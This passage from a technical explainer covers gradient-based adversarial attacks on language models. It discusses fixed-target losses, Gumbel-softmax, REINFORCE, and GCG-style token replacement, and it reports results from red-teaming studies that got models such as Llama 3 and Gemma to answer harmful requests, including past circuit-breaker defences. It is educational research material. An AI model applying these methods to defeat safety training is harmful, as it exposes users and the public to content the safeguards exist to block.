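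The judge in this calculation can be anything that returns a number, whether a human reader or a neural network, because the formula for the gradient uses the scores but not their derivatives. The sampled text is still non-differentiable, so the attacker can get a gradient only from changes in how likely the model is to write each text, not from changes in the text itself.

### Too many replies to add up

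For a reply of T tokens, the expected score is a sum over every possible reply y:

S = Σ P(y)·s(y), with P(y) = p(y₁)·p(y₂ | y₁)·…·p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

All the probabilities also depend on the prompt. Every factor is differentiable, so the exact gradient exists for replies of any length. For a one-token reply, computing it means scoring all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is laborious but possible. A 20-token reply can take 50,257²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴, which is too many to score. Hung and Corcoran describe the same problem in training a text generator in *What's good for the goose is good for the GANder*, where the computation needed for the exact expected score grows exponentially with sentence length.

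Nearly all of these replies are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability, but excluding them can still leave too many to enumerate. If only five tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be about 95 trillion replies of 20 tokens. With two plausible tokens per position, there would be about a million, which is few enough to enumerate, but at 200 tokens there would be about 10⁶⁰.

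An attacker could also sum exactly over one position at a time. Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MASKGAN*, considered a version of this for training a text generator. At each position they would score every possible next token, not only the one the generator sampled, given the tokens it had already written. For 20 positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million scores. The earlier tokens are still sampled, so the result is an estimate of the gradient and not the exact sum. Fedus and his co-authors expected this method to give less noisy estimates but require more computation.

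### Which goals meet the barrier

An attacker has to deal with sampling only if the loss depends on text that the model has sampled, because the gradient cannot pass back through the sampling step. If the loss depends directly on the model's probabilities, the attacker can still compute the gradient.

| Attacker's goal | What the loss depends on | Does sampling block the gradient? |
|---|---|---|
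| Change a text classifier's label | Probabilities of the labels | No |
| Make one given token likely to come next | Probability of that token | No |
| Make a fixed reply likely | Probabilities of the reply's tokens | No |
| Raise a judge's score of whatever the model writes | Sampled text | Yes |
| Change the result of an agent's tool calls | Sampled commands and what they do | Yes |

The attacks on film and restaurant reviews, from Papernot and colleagues onwards, targeted a classifier's label, so they had to handle discrete input but not sampled output. The GPT-2 experiment that started from a friendly greeting also avoided sampling, because its target was a fixed two-word insult. Instead of sampling a reply, the attacker feeds the earlier tokens of the fixed reply to the model (teacher forcing) and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to each next token.

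But a fixed reply often describes an attacker's goal poorly. Someone who wants a forbidden answer would accept thousands of wordings, and a judge can give all of them a high score. Choosing one wording restores the gradient but ignores the others.

In the last row of the table, the model is an agent, meaning that it writes commands for software tools to carry out, such as a web search or a change to a file. The tool returns the result as more text, and the model writes its next command. Sampling each command blocks the gradient, and the tool usually blocks it again, since a file is either deleted or not. The average result is still a smooth function of the prompt's embeddings, but to compute it exactly, the attacker would have to run the tools on every possible sequence of commands.

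### Why ordinary training avoids the problem

GPT-style models learn by gradient descent, which may seem odd if their output is not differentiable. The reason it works is that training does not use the model's output text. Given the sentence about grandma's apple pie, the program feeds in the six tokens before "pie", looks up the probability that the model gives to "pie", and adjusts the weights to raise it. The loss for a whole text, which Hung and Corcoran write out, is

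J = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where every yₜ comes from the training text. If the model would have sampled "tart", the loss doesn't depend on it. *GANs for Sequence Modeling* explains the absence of an argmax in the same way: during training the earlier tokens come from the data, so there is never an argmax to differentiate.

The method has a drawback called exposure bias. When the model later generates text, it has to continue from its own tokens, including sequences absent from its training data, and errors can build up. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) discusses an attempted remedy called scheduled sampling, in which the developer sometimes replaces the true earlier tokens with the model's own. The correct next token is still taken from the training text, so it may not fit what the model has written. In the blog post's example, the training text is "I like eating elderberry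 jam" and the model has written "I like eating chicken". "Nuggets" would be a sensible continuation, but the program penalises it because the training text has "jam".

Another remedy is for the developer to score the finished text as a whole. The developer then needs the gradient of that score with respect to the model's weights. Sampling blocks this gradient, just as it blocks the gradient with respect to the prompt that an attacker with a judge needs.

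### Generative adversarial networks for text

Researchers met this barrier in another field before anyone tried to attack chatbots. In 2014, the year of the FGSM paper, Goodfellow and others introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that the image is real. To improve the generator, the program computes the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel, much as FGSM would. It then carries the gradient further back and adjusts the generator's weights rather than the pixels, so that the next images look more real.

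Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives one real requirement for the generator, that it be differentiable, and concludes that a generator "cannot produce discrete data, such as one-hot word or character representations". There are two separate problems. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato explain that, by the chain rule, the gradient passed back through discrete samples is always zero. Yu and colleagues describe a second problem, which would remain even if the discriminator's gradient could reach the generator. The gradient calls for a slight change in the generator's output, but the vocabulary probably contains no token that corresponds to so slight a change.

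Yu and colleagues credit this second argument to Goodfellow's 2016 piece *Generative adversarial networks for text*. The argument's best-known illustration, which *GANs for Sequence Modeling* also uses, is that there is no word "penguin + 0.001".

The same barrier occurs outside language. *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) reports it in genetic data where each entry is 0, 1 or 2. Three possible values are enough to cause it, so a smaller vocabulary would not remove it.

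The tutorial lists three possible workarounds. The first is the REINFORCE algorithm, which needs only the scores of sampled texts. The second is the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the argmax with a smooth function. The third is a generator that produces continuous values, which a program then decodes into words. Researchers tried all three, with mixed results.

Yu and colleagues used the first approach to train a generator on 16,394 Chinese quatrains. They asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. The experts attributed 60% of the real poems to a person, compared with 54% of those from the new method and 42% of those from ordinary training. The comparison is small, with only 20 poems of each kind, but it suggests that the generator learned from the discriminator's scores without any gradient passing through the text.

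Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used the Gumbel-softmax to generate arithmetic expressions of at most 12 characters, such as x + x − x/x. Many of the samples they print violate the grammar, and they present the work as a proof of concept. Two years later, Fedus and colleagues judged that smooth substitutes for sampling had not yet shown strong results with GANs on discrete data, and chose reinforcement learning instead.

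Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2019) took the third route in *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*. Their generator produces word vectors, the discriminator evaluates those vectors, and the program looks up the nearest word for each one only when a person needs to read the result. The gradient can pass from the discriminator back to the generator because nothing between them is discrete. But the discriminator never receives the words themselves, so the approach depends on how close the generated vectors are to real word vectors. During training, the vector for the start-of-sentence marker matched its nearest neighbour almost perfectly from early on, while the vector for the last of the seven words matched less well.

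Hung and Corcoran ran the experiment closest to an attack. As a check, they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator to fool it, using Yu and colleagues' method on artificial sentences of 20 tokens. After 800 rounds of training, the discriminator's accuracy had fallen surprisingly little, from about 99.5% to about 98.5%, even though the generator had the discriminator's scores and could change all of its own weights. One small student project cannot settle how strong such methods are, but this generator had far more freedom than an attacker who can only edit a prompt.

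## Three ways to get a gradient past the sampling step

The exact gradient of the expected score is infeasible to compute for all but the shortest replies. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, call it impractical even for a single discrete choice when the loss is a neural network. An attacker has three options that need less computation: choose the reply in advance, replace each sampled token with a smooth mixture of tokens, or estimate the gradient from the scores of a few sampled replies. Choosing the reply in advance gives an exact gradient, but of a quantity that may not match the attacker's goal. Using mixtures biases the gradient, and estimating it from a few sampled replies makes it noisy.

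### Fixing the target text

Suppose the attacker picks a target reply y* of T tokens and looks for a prompt x that makes it likely. The loss is

L(x) = −Σ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁).

The loss is the cross-entropy of the target, as in ordinary training, but the attacker changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. With teacher forcing, the model never samples, so backpropagation gives the gradient.

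The method also takes little compute. Generating a reply takes one forward pass per token, but the tokens of a fixed target are already known, so the attacker can append them to the prompt and get all T probabilities from a single pass. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing the gradient for a 26-token target on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B took about a tenth of a second on one data-centre graphics card.

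Exposure bias, the drawback of teacher forcing in training, does not affect an attacker with a fixed target. The product of the teacher-forced probabilities of the target's tokens is exactly the probability that the model will write the target when it samples from its unmodified probabilities. If that product is above one half, each token's probability is too, so greedy decoding will also write the target.

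The error comes from the choice of target. In the example with three possible answers, "yes" has a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.5 and "maybe" 0.3, and the judge scores them 1, 0 and 0.5. If the attacker fixes "yes" as the target, "maybe" is no better than "no" under the resulting loss, although the judge gives it half a point. The direction that lowers this loss is the one-hot vector of "yes" minus the probabilities, which is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). It lowers the logit of "maybe", whereas the gradient of the expected score, (0.13, −0.175, 0.045), raises it. An FGSM step on the logits with ε = 0.1 increases the expected score from 0.35 to about 0.378 with the fixed target and to about 0.385 with the gradient of the expected score.

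### The right opening and the wrong reply

People who attack chatbots rarely fix a whole reply. They usually fix an opening in which the model agrees to a request it should refuse, and rely on the model to continue in the same spirit. This is reasonable, since each token depends on the ones before it, but the loss measures only the opening. The attacker's real chance of success is

P(success) = P(opening)·P(success | opening) + P(other openings)·P(success | other openings).

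Suppose one prompt produces the chosen opening 60% of the time, but only 5% of those replies do what the attacker wants, and replies with other openings never do. This prompt succeeds 3% of the time. A second prompt produces the opening only 2% of the time, but 30% of the replies that begin differently succeed, so it succeeds at least 29% of the time. The fixed-target loss is 0.51 for the first prompt and 3.91 for the second, so the attacker would keep the first.

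Geisler and colleagues found similar failures. With one of their prompts, Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model from Google, had a probability of over 60% of beginning with the target opening, but it then completed the reply harmlessly. They also saw replies that began with a refusal and gave the forbidden answer anyway. In one attack that used their own objective instead of a fixed target, the probability of the usual opening rose at first, then fell again after a different, harmful reply had become the model's most probable one.

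The fixed-target objective has been called inconsistent because improving its value does not necessarily make the attack stronger. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore return a prompt that fails.

### Softening the sample

An attacker who wants to use a judge can instead change the sampling step. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the argmax in the Gumbel-max trick with a softmax:

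yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is a soft token, which is a list of weights that add up to 1, instead of a one-hot vector. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread. With the noise drawn earlier for the three answers, which made "yes" win, the weights are as follows.

| Temperature τ | yes | no | maybe | Derivative of the weight of "yes" with respect to its logit |
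|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Argmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A language model can process a soft token, because multiplying the token's weights by the embedding matrix gives a weighted average of the embeddings. A judge can also process soft tokens if it is a neural network with the same vocabulary. Every operation from the prompt to the score is then differentiable.

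At a low temperature the soft token is nearly a real one, but its gradient varies widely from draw to draw. The derivative in the last column is yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ, which can reach 0.25/τ when two tokens are almost tied. At τ = 0.01, most draws give a derivative close to zero, and a rare near-tie gives a derivative of up to 25. At a high temperature the gradient is steadier, but it is computed for a mixture of tokens unlike any real text. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training, but not to zero.

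The gradient is biased at any temperature above zero, because the judge's score for a mixture need not equal the average of its scores for the separate tokens. Consider two judges:

A(y) = y_yes + 0.5·y_maybe

B(y) = y_yes² + 0.5·y_maybe²

Judges A and B both give "yes" 1, "no" 0 and "maybe" 0.5. They score every real answer the same, so the exact gradient of the expected score is also the same for both. But for the soft token at τ = 1, judge A returns 0.59 and judge B returns 0.26. The gradient through a soft token depends on how the judge scores mixtures of tokens, which nobody has trained it to score correctly.

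The bias can be worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained small networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half using 20 discrete choices. The Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 59.0 on test images, compared with 73.1 for the score-function estimator, which is unbiased but noisy. But each choice had only ten options, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

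### Hard tokens forwards, soft tokens backwards

The straight-through estimator avoids giving the model and the judge mixtures to process. The program uses the hard token when it computes the score and pretends, when it computes the gradient, that it had used the soft one. *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, in the words of its title a study of how networks divide up their work, contains a compact formula for this, and the 2020 paper writes it with an operator that blocks the gradient:

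c = [one_hot(argmaxᵢ yᵢ) − y]_stop + y

On the forward pass the two copies of y cancel, leaving the hard token. On the backward pass the program treats the bracket as a constant, so the derivative of c is the derivative of y. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, but the resulting gradient is not the gradient of the function that the program computed on the forward pass.

An older version uses the model's probabilities in place of y on the backward pass. Wang and Bui review a result that identifies its error. The exact gradient depends on the differences between tokens' scores. On average, the straight-through estimator replaces each difference with a first-order estimate, which is the judge's slope at the sampled token multiplied by the step to the other token. FGSM failed on discrete input because it extrapolates from one token to another in the same way.

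For judge A, which is linear, the estimate is exact in every draw. For judge B, the estimate averages (0.046, −0.085, 0.039) over infinitely many draws, while the correct value is (0.13, −0.175, 0.045). All three signs are right, so a step that uses only the signs would be unaffected, but the first entry is too small by a factor of almost three. A judge that curves more sharply between tokens could also reverse the signs.

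ReinMax, a later refinement, averages the judge's slopes at both tokens, which gives exact differences for judge B because its formula is quadratic. Its estimates are noisier, however. When Wang and Bui trained a small autoencoder (a network that compresses data into a few discrete choices and rebuilds it from them), the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with the straight-through estimator. Their own estimators reduce this noise but bring back some of the bias.

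### Sending a safety classifier's gradient back to the prompt

Attackers first used differentiable text generators against classifiers. The Gumbel attack of Yang and colleagues (2020) used a network trained to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. The grey-box attack on sentiment classifiers from 2021 used a generator trained to rewrite whole reviews. Both generators belonged to the attacker, and the target classifier returned only a label.

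Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, applied the idea to a language model's own output. Red teaming means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can correct it. The prompt in their method is a table of probabilities, with one distribution over the vocabulary for each of six positions. The program draws a soft token from each distribution and feeds these into the language model, a version of Google's LaMDA with 2 billion parameters. The model then writes four soft tokens, each of which becomes input for the next:

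ỹₜ = G(p(x̃, ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁)),

where G is the Gumbel-softmax and x̃ the soft prompt. A safety classifier, also based on LaMDA, returns the probability that the reply is safe. The program backpropagates from this probability through the classifier and all four decoding steps, and adjusts the prompt's probabilities to lower it. The weights of the model and the classifier stay fixed. At the end, the program takes the most probable token in each position, so the finished prompt consists of real tokens.

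The researchers collected 200 prompts with each method and had the model answer each prompt with 15 ordinary tokens. A larger classifier not used in the search then judged the replies. They compared their method with a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write such prompts, and with human-written prompts from an existing dataset. The table gives the percentage of the 200 prompts that were both distinct and successful.

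| Method | Larger classifier, reply only | Larger classifier, prompt and reply | Classifier used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft decoding | 12% | 33% | 71% |
| Soft decoding, with a penalty for unlikely prompts | 62% | 86% | 94% |
| Soft decoding, classifier sees only the reply | 57% | 42% | 24% |
| Soft decoding, used to train a prompt-writing model | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 11% | 10% |
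| Prompts written by people | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The basic method succeeded 71% of the time according to the classifier it had optimised against, but only 12% of the time when the larger classifier judged the reply alone, no better than reinforcement learning. It largely exploited the first classifier's mistakes. When the prompt was offensive, that classifier sometimes rated an innocuous reply as unsafe. Hiding the prompt from it during the search prevented this and raised the 12% figure to 57%. The search also drifted into German in several variants, possibly because the classifier was less reliable in German than in English. Using a classifier as the judge can therefore reintroduce the mismatch that a fixed target causes, because the gradient leads to whatever the classifier scores highly, including replies it scores wrongly.

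On a version of LaMDA with additional safety training, 20% of the basic method's prompts still succeeded, judged on the reply alone, while reinforcement learning produced no successful prompts. But several of the sampled replies only repeated or completed an antisemitic typographic symbol. Wichers and colleagues counted these as unsafe under a special rule because the classifier missed the symbol. Hiding the prompt from the classifier had helped a lot before, but on the safer model its success rate was only 3%.

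Reinforcement learning produced far more natural prompts. Two of the co-authors rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence. Those from reinforcement learning all scored 5 out of 5, while the gradient methods averaged between 1.4 and 2.9. The comparison of success rates may favour the gradient methods, because the researchers tried 500 to 1,000 settings for each gradient method and 40 for reinforcement learning.

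Each run took three to five minutes on a small group of Google's TPU chips, for a reply of only four tokens. Every soft token affects all the later ones, so the program has to keep the intermediate results of every decoding step and work backwards through the steps one at a time, whereas teacher forcing lets it process all positions together. Any error from using a mixture also carries over into the next step, where the model computes its probabilities from an input that doesn't correspond to any real text.

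Wichers and colleagues had to fix the number of prompt and reply tokens in advance, and they acknowledge that the method will probably miss unsafe replies that only emerge at greater length. In a small test of the variant that hides the prompt from the classifier, nine prompt tokens and six reply tokens scored 85%, judged on the reply alone, compared with 57% for the standard six and four. The method also requires a differentiable classifier, so it cannot use a human judge or a rule such as "the file was deleted".

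### Estimating the gradient from scores

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, works with any judge that returns a number. It starts from the fact that the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, and therefore ∇P = P·∇log P. Substituting this into the gradient of the expected score gives

∇S = Σ s(y)·∇P(y) = Σ P(y)·s(y)·∇log P(y).

The last expression is an average over the model's own replies. The attacker can therefore sample a reply, multiply the gradient of its log probability by its score, and repeat. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the exact gradient and approaches it as the number of samples grows.

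For each of the three answers, the gradient of log p with respect to the logits is the one-hot vector of the sampled token minus the vector of probabilities. Multiplying this gradient by the answer's score gives the estimate in the third column. For the fourth column, we subtract the expected score, 0.35, from each score before multiplying.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Estimate from one sample | Estimate with 0.35 subtracted from the score |
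|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) | (0.52, −0.325, −0.195) |
| no | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.07, −0.175, 0.105) |
| maybe | 0.3 | (−0.1, −0.25, 0.35) | (−0.03, −0.075, 0.105) |
| Weighted mean | | (0.13, −0.175, 0.045) | (0.13, −0.175, 0.045) |

The weighted mean in both columns is the exact gradient, but single samples can be far from it. Without the subtraction, half of all samples give zero, and none of the three possible estimates has the correct signs (+, −, +). An attacker who took an FGSM step after one sample would always move at least one logit the wrong way or not move at all. The true entry for "maybe" is 0.045, and its single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the attacker would have to average about 26 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the entry.

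The number subtracted from the scores is called a baseline. It leaves the mean unchanged because the average of ∇log P over the model's own samples is zero. In this example it cuts the total variance by about 70%, and the entry for "maybe" then needs about 7 samples instead of 26. An answer of "no" now provides information too, because a below-average score is a reason to make that answer less likely. Real attackers don't know the expected score, but they can use the average score of their other samples.

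The fixed target is a special case of this estimate. If the sampler returned "yes" every time, with a score of 1, the estimate would always be (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), the same direction the fixed-target loss gave. The estimate would then have no noise but would be biased, both because the sampler no longer represents what the model would write.

For a long reply, the attacker samples the whole text, gets one score for it, and then runs the model on it under teacher forcing to compute the gradient of its log probability. Each sample therefore requires a full generation and a run of the judge, in addition to the single pass that a fixed target needs. The same score is also applied to every token, although perhaps only a few of them affected it. Jang and colleagues note that the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample.

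If a well-defended model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 replies, the attacker needs about 7,000 samples for an even chance of seeing one. Until one appears, every score is zero or close to it, and so is the gradient estimate.

### Replacing the fixed target with a judge

Geisler and colleagues addressed this problem by supplementing the model's own samples with other replies. At each step their attack scores up to four replies: one random sample, the model's most probable reply, the usual fixed opening with a continuation, and the most useful harmful reply found so far. The attack then makes replies that score above the average of the others more likely and the rest less likely. This choice of replies makes the estimator biased again. They mention that a correction is possible in principle, but they kept the simpler version because it worked.

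The paper adds the new objective to two existing attacks and changes little else. One attack replaces tokens, using the gradient to help choose the replacements, and the other is a form of PGD that works on mixtures of tokens. The table gives the percentage of 200 harmful test requests that each attack got the model to answer, according to an automatic judge.

| Model | Token replacement, fixed target | Token replacement, judge's score | PGD, fixed target | PGD, judge's score |
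|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The token-replacement attack used the same judge during the search and in the final count, so it could have exploited the judge in the way Wichers and colleagues found. The PGD attack used a different judge during the search and still improved on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2. Exploiting the judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

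The difference was greatest for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The token-replacement attack succeeded on 2% of requests with a fixed target and on 23% with the new objective. Its success rate reached 50% when the researchers started it from harmful replies they had already obtained from the undefended model, but they could do this only for requests on which that earlier attack had worked. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its replies.

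Further experiments suggest that the gradient estimate accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding one random sample to the fixed target raised the success rate on Llama 3 only from 35% to 36%. Adding the harmful replies found during the attack raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%. The token-replacement attack uses its objective both to suggest replacements, through the gradient, and to choose among them. Using the judge-based objective only for the choice gave most of the benefit. Even with random suggestions, choosing with this objective worked much better than the original attack.

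With the new objective, each step of the token-replacement attack took on average 9.4 times as long as with a fixed target, and each step of PGD took 33.3 times as long. Most of PGD's extra time goes to generating new replies for every small change to the prompt. Even so, on the two models with running-time comparisons, the new objective mostly gave a higher success rate in the same time than token replacement with a fixed target.

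### One denoising step of a diffusion language model

Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with a reply made entirely of mask tokens instead of writing from left to right. They fill in the masks over many steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. Sampling still blocks the gradient, since the model commits to discrete tokens along the way. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, tested two such models, LLaDA and Dream, which used 128 and 512 steps. They considered backpropagation through all the steps to require too much computation.

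Another way is to combine a fixed target with random sampling. The program takes a known answer, hides a random selection of its tokens, and computes how well the model predicts them from the prompt and the remaining tokens. Computing the gradient of this single step with respect to the prompt takes only about 1.5 times the memory of ordinary use. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible selections, which diffusion models minimise in training. This differs from the gradient for text the model generates starting from only masks.

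Yadav and colleagues used this gradient to look for short suffixes that would make the models answer trivia questions wrongly. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) for suffixes of four or eight tokens, and the average size of the gradient. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Model | Type | Accuracy without an attack | Largest drop | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
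| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.185 | −0.02 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 0.545 | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 0.220 | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.400 | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The attack barely affected the diffusion models, although their gradients were about as large as the left-to-right models' gradients, or larger. During the search, the left-to-right models' loss rose steadily, while the diffusion models' loss swung up and down. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the random selection of hidden tokens, since a different selection can change the gradient's direction considerably. The three-token example has the same problem on a small scale, because no single sample gives the correct signs.

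The experiment used only one sample per step, though using more would be the obvious remedy, and it ran for 50 steps on 50 test questions. The diffusion models also started with lower accuracy, which makes the drops hard to compare. Yadav and colleagues claim only that the models resist short suffixes under this small budget. They cite another attack, designed for diffusion models, that mixes mask tokens into the prompt and gets past the safety training nearly every time.

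## Using the gradient to rank token replacements

Fixing the target text gives an attacker an exact gradient with respect to the prompt's embeddings, but a small step along it still ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by considering only replacements of one token with another. It uses the gradient to predict how much each replacement would change the loss, whereas FGSM uses the gradient to compute the step itself. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on chatbots, ranks tokens by the same prediction.

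### One backward pass scores the whole vocabulary

Suppose the prompt contains token a at some position, and the attacker considers putting token v there instead. The embedding at that position then moves from e_a to e_v. If the loss were linear between the two points, it would change by the product of this move and the gradient at the current embedding:

L(v) − L(a) ≈ (e_v − e_a)·∇L

This is the first-order estimate that FGSM uses, but the attacker can now move only from the current token's embedding to the embedding of another token in the vocabulary. The attacker looks for the move whose dot product with the gradient is lowest, or highest in an untargeted attack.

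The term e_a·∇L is the same for every candidate, so only e_v·∇L affects the ranking. Computing e_v·∇L for every token v gives the vector Eᵀ∇L, which is the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. The estimated change in loss from replacing a with v is this vector's entry for v minus its entry for a. Some papers use the gradient with respect to the embedding and others use the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, but both give the same ranking.

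One backward pass gives the gradient at every position of the prompt. To score the vocabulary at one position, the program multiplies that position's gradient by the embedding matrix, which takes as many multiplications as the model's last step, from a vector to the logits. *AutoPrompt* (2020) accordingly states that producing a shortlist takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. With 20 replaceable positions and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there are about a million single replacements, and measuring the loss of each would take about a million forward passes. The gradient estimate ranks them all with the computation of about three forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly as much as two.

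### From single letters to chatbot prompts

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on a classifier that read news items letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. One item, about the 100th birthday of the South African township Soweto, mentioned a "mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label the story science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, for example, allows 13,800 such single-character changes. Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the classifier on all of them to find the best one.

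When one change is not enough, HotFlip computes a new gradient for each altered text and adds up the estimates for all the changes so far. It continues from the ten versions with the highest totals, a procedure called beam search. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Random letter changes, which the attacker tested by querying the classifier, succeeded less often.

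HotFlip ranks the altered texts by their estimated losses alone, without comparing measured losses. It probably still works when some estimates are bad, because a news item has many letters and several good changes are enough. Replacing words gave it far fewer options, because Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, to preserve the meaning. Under these rules they could create adversarial examples for only 2% of the film-review sentences that their word-level classifier got right.

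Retraining the letter-based classifier on HotFlip's altered texts lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Retraining with noise on the embeddings, the method of Miyato and colleagues, lowered it only to 87.4%. The comparison favours training on HotFlip's texts because the test attack was also HotFlip. Still, training on points between tokens evidently gave limited protection against real replacements.

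In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen error when placed in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and used it to rank the vocabulary at each position of the sequence. In a step that HotFlip lacks, they then ran the model on the best-ranked candidates and kept those with the lowest measured loss. They also tried projected gradient descent, but the ranking converged faster.

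Wallace and colleagues attacked classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on sentences that did follow from about 89% to below 1%. This held for the two models that supplied the gradients and for a third that the search had not used. The researchers attribute the effect to a bias that the classifiers had learned from their training data. Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the researchers had banned words that express sentiment.

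*AutoPrompt* uses the ranking to find tokens that, when added to an input, get a language model to perform a classification task it already has the knowledge for. The search starts with placeholder tokens and repeatedly looks for replacements that make the correct label more likely.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, then applied the method to chatbots in an attack called GCG. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a request and uses the fixed-target loss, with an agreeable opening as the target. At each step, the program uses one gradient to shortlist the best-ranked tokens for every position in the string. It then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from these shortlists, computes the true loss of each, and makes the replacement with the lowest loss. The published algorithm makes this replacement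 even if it increases the loss.

AutoPrompt works the same way as GCG except that it chooses a single position in advance and tests replacements only there. In a test that required the model Vicuna to reproduce a given string exactly, AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%. Zou and colleagues report that GCG is far better even when both methods test the same number of replacements per step. A plausible reason is that many positions offer no improvement at a given step, and AutoPrompt can end up testing its whole batch of replacements at one of them.

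### Why the attacker has to measure the loss

The four-token vocabulary shows how wrong the ranking can be. The text contains the token a, where the loss is 1.25 and its gradient is (1, −2), and the attacker wants to lower the loss.

| Replacement | Move from a | Distance | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | −3 | −1 |
| c | (−2, 1.5) | 2.50 | −5 | +1.25 |
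| d | (0.5, −1) | 1.12 | +2.5 | +3.75 |

The estimate ranks c first, but c doubles the loss. In this example, the error of each estimate is exactly the squared distance between the old and new embeddings, which is 2 for b, 6.25 for c and 1.25 for d. For a real model, the leading part of the error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the embedding and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Along any one direction, this part grows with the square of the distance. The linear estimate also keeps falling with distance in the downhill direction, so the ranking tends to favour distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable.

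An attacker who always followed this ranking would get stuck. At c, the gradient is (−3, 1) and the estimates are −7.5 for a, −3.5 for b and −10 for d, so the attacker would choose d next. At d, c has the best estimate, −15. The attack would therefore alternate between c and d forever, with losses of 2.5 and 5, and never try b.

Measuring the loss directly prevents this. Starting from token a, the attacker shortlists the two best-ranked tokens, c and b, runs the model on both, and keeps b, which has the lowest loss of all four. The gradient is still useful because it correctly excludes d, which saves a forward pass. The saving is much larger with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The estimate only has to be accurate enough to put a good token somewhere in the shortlist, which is much easier than ranking the best token first.

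Measuring the loss also accounts for interactions between tokens. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the prompt stays the same, so adding the estimates for two simultaneous replacements would ignore how attention combines the tokens. GCG replaces one token per step and measures the loss of the complete text, so each choice reflects the current surrounding tokens.

### Direction and distance

The product in the estimate depends on both the direction and the length of a move. Token c ranks first because it is far away, although b lies closer to the downhill direction, (−1, 2). The cosine of the angle between a move and that direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, is 0.95 for b and 0.89 for c, so ranking by cosine picks b without any measurement. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking tokens by direction first and considering step size only among the best-aligned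 ones.

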